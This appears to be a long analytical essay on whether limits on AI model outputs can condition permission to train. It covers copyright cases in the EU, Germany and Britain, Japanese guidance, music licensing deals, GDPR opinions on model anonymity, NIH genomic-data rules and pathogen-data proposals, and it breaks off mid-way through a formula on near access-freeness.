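The Advocate General gave more attention to the chatbot's answers, which Gemini produces by retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his test. Publishers have no monopoly on facts, but an answer can infringe if the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. If this happens systematically when users ask about a publisher's articles, the chatbot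 generally also infringes the right to make them available to the public.

The provider is liable for such answers if reusing articles in this way is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures to counter that reuse credibly and effectively. In the newspaper case, the developer's filter would therefore affect who is liable for the copied article but not whether the training was lawful, so this is a rule of output liability.

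Like Company's example probably fails the test, according to Rijo. Szpunar says Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place, but he does not specify what those measures must be. KIberblick suggests telling the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and automatically comparing the output with the source.

Schrepel's main criticism is that Szpunar overestimates what publishers can do to protect themselves. Szpunar believes publishers have a strong bargaining position because they can block scraping and chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. But he acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may suffer in search results. Schrepel points out that a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another's articles, whereas the publisher risks losing the search engine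 that brings it most of its readers. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have said they will respect a shared robots.txt signal against training, but KIberblick notes that the signal does not cover retrieval.

The opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges often follow such opinions. As of early November, they had set no date for a judgment, and the case was still pending when Schrepel wrote in mid-November.

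### Are training and output one act or two?

Szpunar had alarmed some copyright lawyers at the hearing earlier in 2026. While asking Google which country's law applied to training outside Hungary, he suggested that the Court might have to consider the whole chain of actions that led to a possible infringement. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, took this as a proposal to stop analysing training and outputs separately.

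Szpunar only raised the idea in questions, but the argument behind it seems to run as follows:

1. A publisher in Hungary suffers harm when a chatbot gives Hungarian users its articles.
2. Several actions contributed to that harm, and the training was one of them.
3. When several actions lead to the same harm, a court should consider them together to decide where the damage occurred. Szpunar cited *Acacia*, a case about design rights, in support.
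4. A Hungarian court may therefore have to consider the training together with the answer, even if the training happened in another country.

Google's lawyer disputed the third premise, arguing that copyright consists of separate rights, so a court has to examine copying a book and distributing the copy as separate acts. Google accepted that Hungarian law could apply to an answer in Hungary, but said that law could not apply to training elsewhere. The lawyer relied on *Austro-Mechana*, a cloud storage case in which the Court had analysed separate acts differently. Szpunar replied that the comparison did not hold because that case was about private copying.

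Guadamuz also disputes the second premise, arguing that many chatbot answers come from retrieval and may not depend at all on a particular article being in the training data. This objection is strong in *Like Company*, where nobody had shown that Google trained on the articles. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between the training question and the facts of the case "spurious at best".

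Another of Guadamuz's reasons for treating training and output as separate acts is that they may happen in different countries. A developer may train a model in a country where the copying is lawful and offer it in one where the copying would not be. If a court merged the two acts, the second country's law could in effect govern training done in the first. He also fears that courts would treat any later use of a model as an extension of its training, even when the output reproduces nothing protected.

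His objection to Szpunar's analogy is weaker. Szpunar had compared the problem to a book that someone copies without permission in one country and distributes in another. Guadamuz says training is more like a person who reads a copy in one country and recites or summarises it in another, because a model "does not contain any copies as such". That is true of most works in the training data, but when a model has memorised a book, Szpunar's comparison with distributing a copy fits much better. (Google funded Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a separate academic study of the case.)

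The IPKat agreed with Google that different rights are separate, but took a contrary view of memorisation. In a post on another Advocate General's opinion, it concluded that incidental copies are still copies, and suggested that this could help settle whether memorisation matters. So a court can treat training and output as separate acts and still find a third problem, a copy inside the model's weights.

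In his written opinion, Szpunar treats training and the chatbot's answers in separate parts, under different rules, and finds only the answers relevant to the dispute. Even with this separation, an output can be evidence about the training. If a chatbot recites an article that it did not retrieve and nobody pasted in, a judge can infer that the article was in the training data and that the model's weights hold a version of it.

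### Song lyrics in the weights

A court in Munich made that inference on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced lyrics by nine songwriters in response to simple requests. The Munich I Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this made the models copies of them, and that the text in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright too. It held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the answers.

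The court accepted that Article 4, through the German law that implements it, can apply to generative training. According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that analysis itself needs no permission under copyright. The exception covers the copies that analysis requires, such as converted files and backups made while assembling the training data, but not copies that remain inside the model. GEMA's claim about memorisation did not include the preparatory copies, because OpenAI had made those in the United States.

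A filter helped Anthropic in *Bartz*, but no filter would remove the copy that the Munich court found in the weights. If the chatbot in the newspaper case drew the ninth-month article from its weights, then under the Munich court's reasoning the model would have been an infringing copy from the day training ended. The article would have revealed an infringement that had continued through the eight months before it appeared.

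Wyczik thinks the court confused being able to reconstruct a text with storing a copy of it. He cites research estimating that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could hold around 450 megabytes, far less than the hundreds of gigabytes or more in its training data. He infers that models cannot store entire works verbatim. The estimate does show that a model can memorise only a small part of its training data, but that part could include whole song lyrics. A lyric takes up about two kilobytes, so 450 megabytes would have room for more than 200,000 of them.

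Wyczik's point about evidence is stronger. The court relied partly on small fragments, including a 25-word chorus. He wants claimants to show that they can extract a text repeatedly and at length, and to measure how probable the model makes it compared with other text. Such tests would help distinguish a memorised chorus from a phrase a model might produce by chance.

Wyczik also defines a copy as something that exists only when someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Outputs would then decide whether a model is a copy. A text that researchers could recover only with thousands of contrived prompts would not count, but a text that appears after an ordinary request probably would. Since ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests, OpenAI might lose even under Wyczik's definition.

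Wyczik's remaining argument relies on an EU rule that lets people include a work incidentally "in other material". The Munich court held that the other material must itself be a work, which a model is not. Wyczik argues that the directive's wording is wider, and he thinks unintended and rare memorisation should qualify. Outputs would then matter in another way, because a developer whose model often reproduced its training data would struggle to call the copying incidental.

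The law firm Hannes Snellman expected OpenAI to appeal.

### Britain reaches the opposite result

One week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of photographs without consent. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim over the outputs, after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them.

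Getty's remaining, narrower claim was that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its works. British law forbids importing such a copy, even if it was made abroad. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, like software. But she found that the model's weights did not store Getty's photographs and never had, so the model was not a copy of them. Getty partly won its trade mark claim because some generated images contained its watermark. The law firm Herzog notes that these instances were historic and limited, and that the judgment does not settle whether training itself is legal.

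The London and Munich courts disagree about what a model is, but they also had different evidence. GEMA could show the court lyrics that the chatbot had produced. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because developers had copied works to make it, and did not try to prove that the weights held particular photographs. A future claimant in London who could show memorised images might do better, at least against the model that produced them. In December 2025 Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

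The result gives a developer that wants to serve British customers an odd incentive to train abroad. If it does, and nobody can show that the weights contain protected works, it can offer the model in Britain without British copyright law applying to the training. Keeping protected works out of the model's outputs also helps the developer, because it avoids liability for the outputs and leaves claimants without the best evidence that the model is a copy.

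### The duty in the EU code of practice

The EU also deals with outputs through the AI Act, which is separate from copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers of general-purpose models one way to show that they meet the Act's duty to have a copyright policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

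The fourth of the copyright chapter's five measures concerns outputs. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and to forbidding infringing uses in their terms. A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence need only warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited, because a ban would conflict with the licence. It still needs the technical safeguards. The measure applies whether the provider runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

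This is a duty to take precautions, and a single copied article would not show that a provider had broken it. The code doesn't set an acceptable rate of copying or require a particular technique, so a provider could train its model to memorise less, block copied text with an output filter, or both.

Breaking the duty also has no direct effect on the permission to train. The European Commission can fine a provider that violates the AI Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but the text and data mining exception does not mention the code. Following the code would not protect a provider from a copyright claim. A provider with an excellent filter might satisfy the fourth measure and still lose in Munich, where the copy in the weights is unlawful even if users never see it.

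The duty might matter indirectly if judges took it into account, though the code itself doesn't require them to. Szpunar would hold a provider without credible and effective countermeasures liable for its chatbot's answers, and a judge assessing those countermeasures could consider whether the provider had followed the code. A judge applying the three-step test to a particular kind of training could also consider safeguards when deciding how much the outputs harm rightholders.

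### Japan asks what the developer intended

Japanese law connects the two stages more directly. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone use a work, to the extent necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or letting others enjoy them, such as data analysis. For example, a program can count word patterns across a million novels without anyone enjoying what the novels express. The exception covers commercial use and, unlike Article 4 of the EU directive, has no opt-out.

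In March 2024 a committee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs issued guidance called *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*. Under this guidance, the exception in Article 30-4 does not apply if even one of the developer's purposes is to let people enjoy the expression in the works used for training. Suppose a company fine-tunes an image model on one illustrator's drawings so that it will reproduce parts of them. The company needs a licence because, besides analysing data, it wants its customers to enjoy the illustrator's expression. If it wants only images in a similar style, the exception generally still applies, since copyright does not protect style.

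A developer's purpose is hard to prove directly, but outputs can be evidence of it. The committee says that a few outputs resembling works in the training data will not normally show that the developer meant to reproduce them, so the training remains lawful. If such outputs are markedly frequent, that can be one factor in inferring that the developer had this purpose when it trained the model. Frequent resemblance therefore helps show that the developer never had permission, rather than ending a permission it had.

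In the newspaper case, a single article copied in the chatbot's output would probably not affect whether the training was permitted. If the chatbot regularly reproduced articles in answer to ordinary questions, the newspaper would have some evidence that the developer had intended this, though the inference would be uncertain because memorisation can be accidental. The developer could answer the accusation with records showing that it had removed duplicates and tested for memorisation. It would find it harder to defend itself if it had deliberately trained on the same articles repeatedly.

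The committee did not say how many similar outputs are "markedly frequent", or whether to count them per prompt, per user or per work. Its guidance also doesn't bind the courts, which ultimately decide what Article 30-4 means.

Article 30-4 also does not apply where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, wording that resembles the last part of the three-step test. The committee's example is a developer copying a database for data analysis when the owner sells it for that purpose. In the committee's view, a flood of AI-generated works does not harm authors' interests under copyright law if the new works share only ideas or style with existing works, even if demand for the existing works falls. Judge Chhabria would allow evidence of such a fall in demand to defeat fair use. On the committee's reading of Japanese law, only outputs that share protected expression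 could take training outside Article 30-4 on this ground.

Frequent copying could also lead a court to order a developer to destroy the finished model. The committee thinks courts will not usually do this, because a trained model is not normally a copy of the works in its training data. If a model is highly likely to produce outputs similar to those works, however, a court might decide that the weights still contain their expression. It could then treat the model as a copy, as the Munich court did.

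## What output conditions come with licensed, personal and hazardous data?

The owner of an archive can avoid some of the uncertainty of copyright law by writing a limit on outputs into a licence before training begins. Authorities responsible for personal and biological data can also set terms in advance, but many of their terms restrict who may hold the data or the model rather than what the model may output.

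### Music that stays on the platform

Udio is a start-up whose software generates songs from typed requests. The three major record companies sued it in 2024 for training on their recordings, and the largest of them, Universal Music Group, settled on 29 October 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), the two companies planned a subscription service for 2026 using AI trained on licensed music from Universal's artists.

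Universal and Udio kept most of their agreement private but described some limits on outputs. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* quotes Universal's statement that users' creations would stay "within a walled garden" and that Udio would add fingerprinting and filtering. Fingerprinting software reduces a recording to a short acoustic signature and compares it with the signatures of known recordings. According to The Independent, Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said users would be able to remix their favourite songs but not download the results.

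The ban on downloads limits where a song can go rather than what it contains. A remix may copy much of a Universal recording, because Universal has agreed to allow remixes, but the user can't easily put the remix on another streaming service. This reduces the market dilution that worried Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*, because a new song does much less damage to other artists if it stays on Udio and Universal is paid for the service.

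Warner Music's agreement with Suno, Udio's main rival, was less restrictive. The companies said in November 2025 that paying users could still download songs, up to a monthly limit, and that Suno would retire its existing models once it had launched licensed ones.

Udio runs the filters itself. Neither Udio nor Universal has disclosed how often the filters may fail, whether Universal can audit them, or what happens if users record songs and post them elsewhere. Sanchez said artists would be able to give permission for how Udio uses their music, but a track often has several writers and performers. The Music Artists Coalition, which represents musicians, asked what happens when those writers and performers disagree, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*.

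Standard licences for text seem to concentrate on permission and payment. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* describes a collective licence that covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval and includes an indemnity against third-party claims. In the United States, Copyright Clearance Center's *Addressing Responsible AI with Voluntary Collective Licensing* announces a licence for training models for use outside the developer's organisation. Neither description mentions a limit on outputs. If the full terms contain no limit either, a developer that buys one of these licences can train lawfully regardless of what the model later produces, and a model that copied an article would raise only a question of liability for that output.

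### Is the term a condition or a promise?

If the newspaper wants to limit outputs, its lawyers could write that the developer may copy the archive for training "provided that" the model never outputs more than fifty consecutive words of an article. Or they could permit the copying and, in a separate clause, have the developer agree to prevent such outputs. In American law the first wording probably creates a condition that limits the licence, and the second creates a promise, called a covenant. A developer that breaks a covenant owes damages for breach of contract, but one that copies without meeting a condition has no licence for that copying and may be infringing copyright.

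*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows why owners prefer conditions. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the credits that the licence required. The trial judge treated the credit requirement as a promise, but the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that it was a condition because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the copier met its terms. Jacobsen charged nothing for the software, so he would have struggled to prove that the missing credits had cost him money. A contract claim for a broken promise might therefore have been worth very little, whereas a copyright claim for breaching a condition could support a court order to stop.

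An owner can't turn every term into a condition by choosing the right words. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the publisher of the game *World of Warcraft* had forbidden players to use bots, and MDY sold a bot that played the game for them. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if two things are true:

1. The person's copying goes beyond the scope of the licence.
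2. The owner's complaint concerns one of the exclusive rights in copyright, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

Using a bot broke the rules of the game but did not violate any of those rights, so players who used one had broken a contract without infringing copyright. The judges worried that a software company could otherwise turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

A term against outputting near-verbatim articles has a good chance of being a condition, because such an output copies protected text. A term against imitating a columnist's style probably isn't a condition, because copyright does not protect style. A term against writing unfavourable stories about the newspaper probably isn't one either. The newspaper could enforce either of the last two terms as a promise, but it would have to prove its loss.

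Even a valid condition may apply only to the copied output. When the chatbot returns the article in the ninth month, that copy falls outside the licence, but the developer made its training copies months earlier, while it was complying. For the condition to cover training too, the licence has to state that a forbidden output ends the developer's right to keep the archive and use the model. Courts in Munich and London disagree about what a model contains, which affects how the newspaper can enforce that term. If the weights hold copies of its articles, continued use of the model may infringe copyright; otherwise, the newspaper needs a separate promise that the developer will shut the model down.

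Both kinds of term are weaker if fair use or the European exception already covers the training. The developer then doesn't need the newspaper's permission, so a condition on that permission loses most of its force. A developer that signed the contract anyway may still owe damages for breaking a promise in it. So a newspaper that is unsure whether the law requires a licence has good reason to ask for both a condition and a promise.

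### Can share-alike terms reach a model's outputs?

Some owners let anyone use their work for free on condition that people who adapt it share the adaptation on the same terms. Wikipedia, for example, publishes its text under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, where "SA" stands for ShareAlike. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) examines whether such terms carry over to models and what they produce. A share-alike term is only loosely an output condition, because it governs how people release outputs and would let a model produce almost anything, as long as people could reuse the result.

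The licence's share-alike term is a condition in the sense of *Jacobsen*. Szkalej and Senftleben explain that someone who ignores it is no longer covered by the permission and infringes copyright. Under CC BY-SA 4.0, the permission ends automatically on a breach but returns if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The newspaper could use the same rule in its own licence, though a developer might find 30 days too short to fix a problem in the model's weights.

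The share-alike term applies to an output only if the output is "adapted material", meaning it changes the original in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission. If a chatbot learns from Wikipedia when a bridge opened and states the date in its own words, it has taken only a fact, so the term doesn't apply. If it lightly rewrites three paragraphs of the article, the term might apply. If it repeats them exactly, the term doesn't apply because nothing has been adapted, but whoever publishes the passage still has to credit Wikipedia and name the licence. Most outputs of a general chatbot probably resemble the first example. For the rest, somebody would have to trace the passage to its source.

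The share-alike term is similarly hard to apply to the model itself. Szkalej and Senftleben find serious problems with treating trained models as adapted material, and they identify copyright exceptions as a further obstacle. By its own terms, CC BY-SA 4.0 does not apply where an exception covers the use. In Europe, a developer that can rely on the text and data mining exception may therefore train on share-alike works without accepting the share-alike term.

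They describe two ways forward for the Creative Commons community. It can accept that exceptions prevail, which leaves developers with a lot of freedom and makes share-alike terms marginal for AI. Alternatively, its members can opt out of the European exception and offer a new licence that permits training in return for share-alike obligations on the model, the outputs or both. To reach outputs, the developer would have to bind each company that uses the model, and each company would have to bind its own users. This chain is fragile because a stranger who finds an output online has not agreed to any terms, and if the output contains no protected expression, the original author has no copyright claim against them either.

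### When is a model free of personal data?

An archive can also contain facts about people that the newspaper cannot license. Suppose a 2009 article gives the name and street of a woman who testified in a burglary trial. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the developer needs a legal basis for using those details, even if the newspaper has agreed to the training.

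The European Data Protection Board brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, answers questions from the Irish authority about AI models. The first was whether a trained model still counts as personal data. If it doesn't, the model is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it, although the regulation still applied to collecting the data and training the model.

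The Board rejected the idea that models are always anonymous because they contain only numbers. It wrote that a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

1. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model.
2. The likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

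Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. A model would fail if it readily gave users the witness's street, even if it revealed nothing about a million other people. The low average rates of memorisation that developers report are therefore not enough, because a few unusual records may account for most of the risk. A general chatbot that answers questions about politicians from its weights would probably fail, but a small model that sorts invoices might pass.

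An output filter can reduce the second likelihood but not always the first. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data, so a filter offers less protection if the developer releases the weights. The EDPB also tells authorities to look at choices before and during training, such as removing personal details or using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model.

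The developer has to supply the evidence, and the national authority reviews it case by case. The authority should examine how often and how well the developer tested the model, and should treat a successful test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks it covered. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, the authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant". It listed technological developments as a factor, so a model that passes today could fail after researchers publish a better extraction method.

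### How output filters affect permission to train

Most developers of large models can't ask everyone in the data for consent, so they usually rely on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis, which requires three things. The developer must have a legitimate interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest, with no less intrusive way to do so. And the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the developer's interest.

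Outputs affect the third requirement, because training does the witness more harm if the chatbot is likely to reveal to strangers where she lived. The EDPB lists output filters among the safeguards that a developer can add when the balance seems to go against the developer. Another is a procedure for people to report personal data in a model's answers, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try to remove the data through unlearning. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those data. But safeguards that the GDPR already requires do not count further in the developer's favour.

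This is mostly a retrospective test, since no authority has to approve the training beforehand. It is also partly a prior condition, because the developer has to weigh these interests before it trains and keep a record of its reasoning. The filter is only one consideration. A developer with an excellent filter could still fail if it scraped medical forums whose users had no reason to expect it. Removing nearly all the names before training could let a developer pass even with a mediocre filter.

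### What happens after unlawful training

If an authority decides that the developer had no legal basis for training on the archive, it can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to delete the data it used unlawfully. If deleting only that data is impossible, the authority may order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model, provided that is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a remedy that might make such an order unnecessary.

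Whether the model can stay in use depends partly on whether personal data remain in its weights. If they do and the same developer runs the model, the authority decides case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company runs the model, the authority should ask whether that company properly checked how the developer trained it. Ignoring a published ruling against the developer would count against the company, while filters it can't bypass may count in its favour.

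In the Board's view, unlawful training should not affect a model's later operation if the developer anonymised the model before anyone used it. The authority can still punish the training, but the GDPR no longer applies to the model. This differs from the position of Utsunomiya and colleagues on copyright, that nothing done later can make an unauthorised copy lawful. Anonymisation doesn't make the original training lawful either, but it can allow the model to stay in use. That possibility gives a developer that trained unlawfully a strong reason to remove personal data, though critics could fairly object that it also lets the developer keep much of what it gained from breaking the law.

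### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to local habits, and they saw no equally effective way to do that without user data. In weighing this interest against those of the people affected, they stressed that the posts were already public, that Meta removed some identifying details, and that users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. People who appeared in other users' posts could not protect themselves this way, but the judges still thought the harm to them was too small to outweigh Meta's interest.

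Outputs played a limited part in this reasoning. The court recognised that a model might memorise and reveal personal data, but considered this unlikely for details that appear only once. It also found it sufficiently likely that Meta's safeguards would reduce the risks. It declined to weigh other harms the finished model might cause, such as disinformation or manipulation, because it thought they were too hard to foresee and people could bring separate claims over them. For such harms, the court thus preferred output liability to an output condition.

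The court was less sure about sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that people who publish such facts about themselves lose the protection for those facts. For sensitive facts about somebody else, the judges held that the ban takes effect only when that person asks for removal. This reading helps developers, because a large collection of posts will certainly contain such facts, but it is open to challenge because the person may never learn that the post exists. The judges thought the question might need to go to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

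The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because the court examined the case only in summary form. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the ruling is final, but the parties can still bring full proceedings. The Irish authority, which supervises Meta, had not prohibited the training either, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards were effective and adequate. This requirement is closer to a continuing condition than anything in the ruling, though the authority did not say in advance what result would make it intervene.

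The law may soon be clearer about the legal basis for using personal data in AI. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would keep the existing definition of personal data. It would therefore still be unclear when a model is anonymous.

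None of this is law yet. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides then have to negotiate. The privacy group noyb opposes the change, which its *AI* (2026) describes as "creating massive loopholes for AI".

### Genomic data: the model counts as data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps collections of human genetic data that researchers can use only with its approval. A person's genome can reveal their risk of disease and identify their relatives, so researchers must sign an agreement not to pass the data to anyone outside the approved project.

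In March 2025 the agency applied that agreement to generative AI. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a model trained on the data, and the model's weights, as "data derivatives". Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They may not keep it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste the data into a public chatbot.

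NIH made the rule because it worries that a model may memorise genetic data and leak them. But the restrictions don't depend on a model's outputs, and they are the same for a model that has memorised nothing as for one that can reproduce a patient's genome. European privacy authorities let a developer prove that its model is anonymous, but NIH gives researchers no such option.

This makes the rule easy to follow and to check. An official can ask who has the weights and whether the researchers deleted them, without knowing anything about extraction. But other scientists can't use harmless models, and may not be able to reproduce results that depend on them. NIH has called the restrictions a temporary pause and asked the public which privacy techniques might allow more sharing. In December 2025 NIH (2025) also sought comments on a common policy for all its controlled-access data and on changes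 to its genomic rules. A future version could permit sharing when a model passes an extraction test, which would turn the rule into an output condition.

### Pathogen data: restricting access before training

A model trained on data about dangerous viruses and bacteria might help someone make a disease spread more easily or evade vaccines. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026) proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. It recommends that nearly all other biological data stay open and that governments review the restrictions regularly.

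The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle live pathogens. Restrictions tighten as the risk rises. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that about 1 percent of data would face any restriction. It also mentions experiments in which developers left the DNA of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Their models became much worse at dangerous tasks but kept useful abilities.

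This is a limit on inputs, and it makes sense partly because checking who downloaded a dataset is much easier than testing for dangerous outputs. The newspaper can compare a chatbot's answer with its own article, but a biologist who wants to know whether a model's new virus design would work may have no original to compare it with. Making the virus to find out could be illegal or catastrophic. A detailed public list of forbidden outputs might also help an attacker.

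It is difficult to decide which data to restrict. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, supports tiered access but considers it an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader set. A model may learn the same thing from related data that remain open if the set is too narrow, but too broad a set will slow vaccine research. Someone with permission to use the most dangerous data could still train a model and give it away, unless the permission also covers the weights, as NIH's does.

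Another proposal, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, controls access to the finished tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers assess risks during development and restrict who can use a tool according to how dangerous it is. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two proposals as complementary. A developer could use both, checking the researchers who train the model and, separately, the people who later use it. Neither proposal makes permission to train depend on the model's outputs.

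### Which conditions are precise?

| Rule or agreement | What it permits | Limit after training | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal and Udio | Training on licensed recordings | Songs stay on the platform, and filters screen them | Udio runs the filters; any audit is private |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | Copying and adapting, with credit | People must share adaptations on the same terms | The copyright owner |
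| GDPR, anonymous model | Using the model outside the GDPR | An "insignificant" likelihood of revealing anyone's data | The developer documents it and the authority reviews it |
| GDPR, legitimate interests | Training on personal data without consent | No fixed limit; filters help the developer's case | The developer first, then the authority or a court |
| NIH genomic data | Training within an approved project | No sharing outside approved users and no keeping the model afterwards | NIH |
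| Pathogen data proposals | Training by people with access to the data | None on outputs | Whoever controls the data |

NIH's rule is the most precise of these because it depends on whether an unapproved person has the weights, not on what the model outputs. Udio's ban on downloads is nearly as clear because it depends on where a file is. The filter is less clear, since nobody outside the two companies knows how similar a song has to be before it is blocked. The pathogen proposals could become equally clear once somebody decides which datasets belong at each level.

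The European test for anonymous models comes closest to a true output condition because it depends on what people could get out of the model. But it is hard to apply, because two honest experts could run different attacks on the same model, find different amounts of personal data and disagree about whether the likelihood of extracting it is insignificant. The legitimate-interests test is vaguer still, since it does not set how much weight a filter gets. A private licence could be more precise than either test by specifying the prompts, the number of attempts and the length of copied text that would count as a breach, but the music companies have not published any such terms.

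## What exactly would a developer have to guarantee?

Suppose the newspaper asks the developer to guarantee that its model will never output an article from the archive. The developer can't honestly agree, because a language model ordinarily gives every sequence of words some probability, however small, and anyone can get an article out of a chatbot by pasting it in and asking for it back. A guarantee that the developer could keep must specify what property the outputs must have, which users and prompts it covers, and what rate of failure the newspaper will tolerate.

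### Prompts and failure rates

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on what a tester types. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting a model with text from the book. Getty got Stable Diffusion to reproduce its trade mark with prompts that imitated the exact grammar of Getty's captions. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to report how much a tester already knew. This may also matter in court, because Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is easy to extract. The newspaper's guarantee might cover only ordinary questions, or also prompts that quote the opening of an article, but it should probably exclude prompts that contain the whole article.

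The failure rate matters because chatbots answer many questions. If the developer promises that at most one answer in a million will break the limit, and the chatbot gives ten million answers a day, the newspaper has accepted up to about ten copied answers a day. The parties also have to decide whether the rate applies to each answer or to each user, because someone who tries five hundred times, with a one-in-a-million chance each time, has about a one-in-two-thousand chance of getting an article.

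### Counting words and judging similarity

The easiest guarantee to check is a limit on verbatim copying, such as no more than fifty consecutive words from any article. A program can compare each answer with the archive and count the matching words. But a model that reproduced an article and changed every fortieth word would pass. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) warns against relying on blocking verbatim output, because the model has still memorised the text.

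A fixed limit also treats all works alike, which copyright law does not. Haviv and colleagues describe protection that ranges from thin to thick. A news report is mostly facts, so its protection is thin and covers little beyond near-verbatim copying. A novel has thick protection, which extends to its distinctive characters and the structure of its story even when they are retold in new words, so a fifty-word limit would suit a newspaper fairly well but a novelist badly.

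The developer could instead promise that no output will be substantially similar to a protected work, which is what a court would ask about. But *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is no agreed way to quantify substantial similarity. The computer scientist Aloni Cohen notes in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that courts in the Ninth Circuit ask whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel", while other courts use other tests.

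A work can resemble another without infringing its copyright. The US Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Neither has copied, so each can hold a copyright. A promise that outputs will never resemble a protected work would rule out such lawful coincidences.

### Near access-freeness

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the example of the poets and builds a definition on the same idea. The definition compares the developer's model with a "safe" model that was not trained on the protected work. If the safe model would have been almost as likely to produce a given output, the output depends little on that work.

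A model is near access-free, with parameter k, if the following holds for every protected work C, every prompt x and every output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2<sup>k</sup> · safe<sub>C</sub>(y | x)

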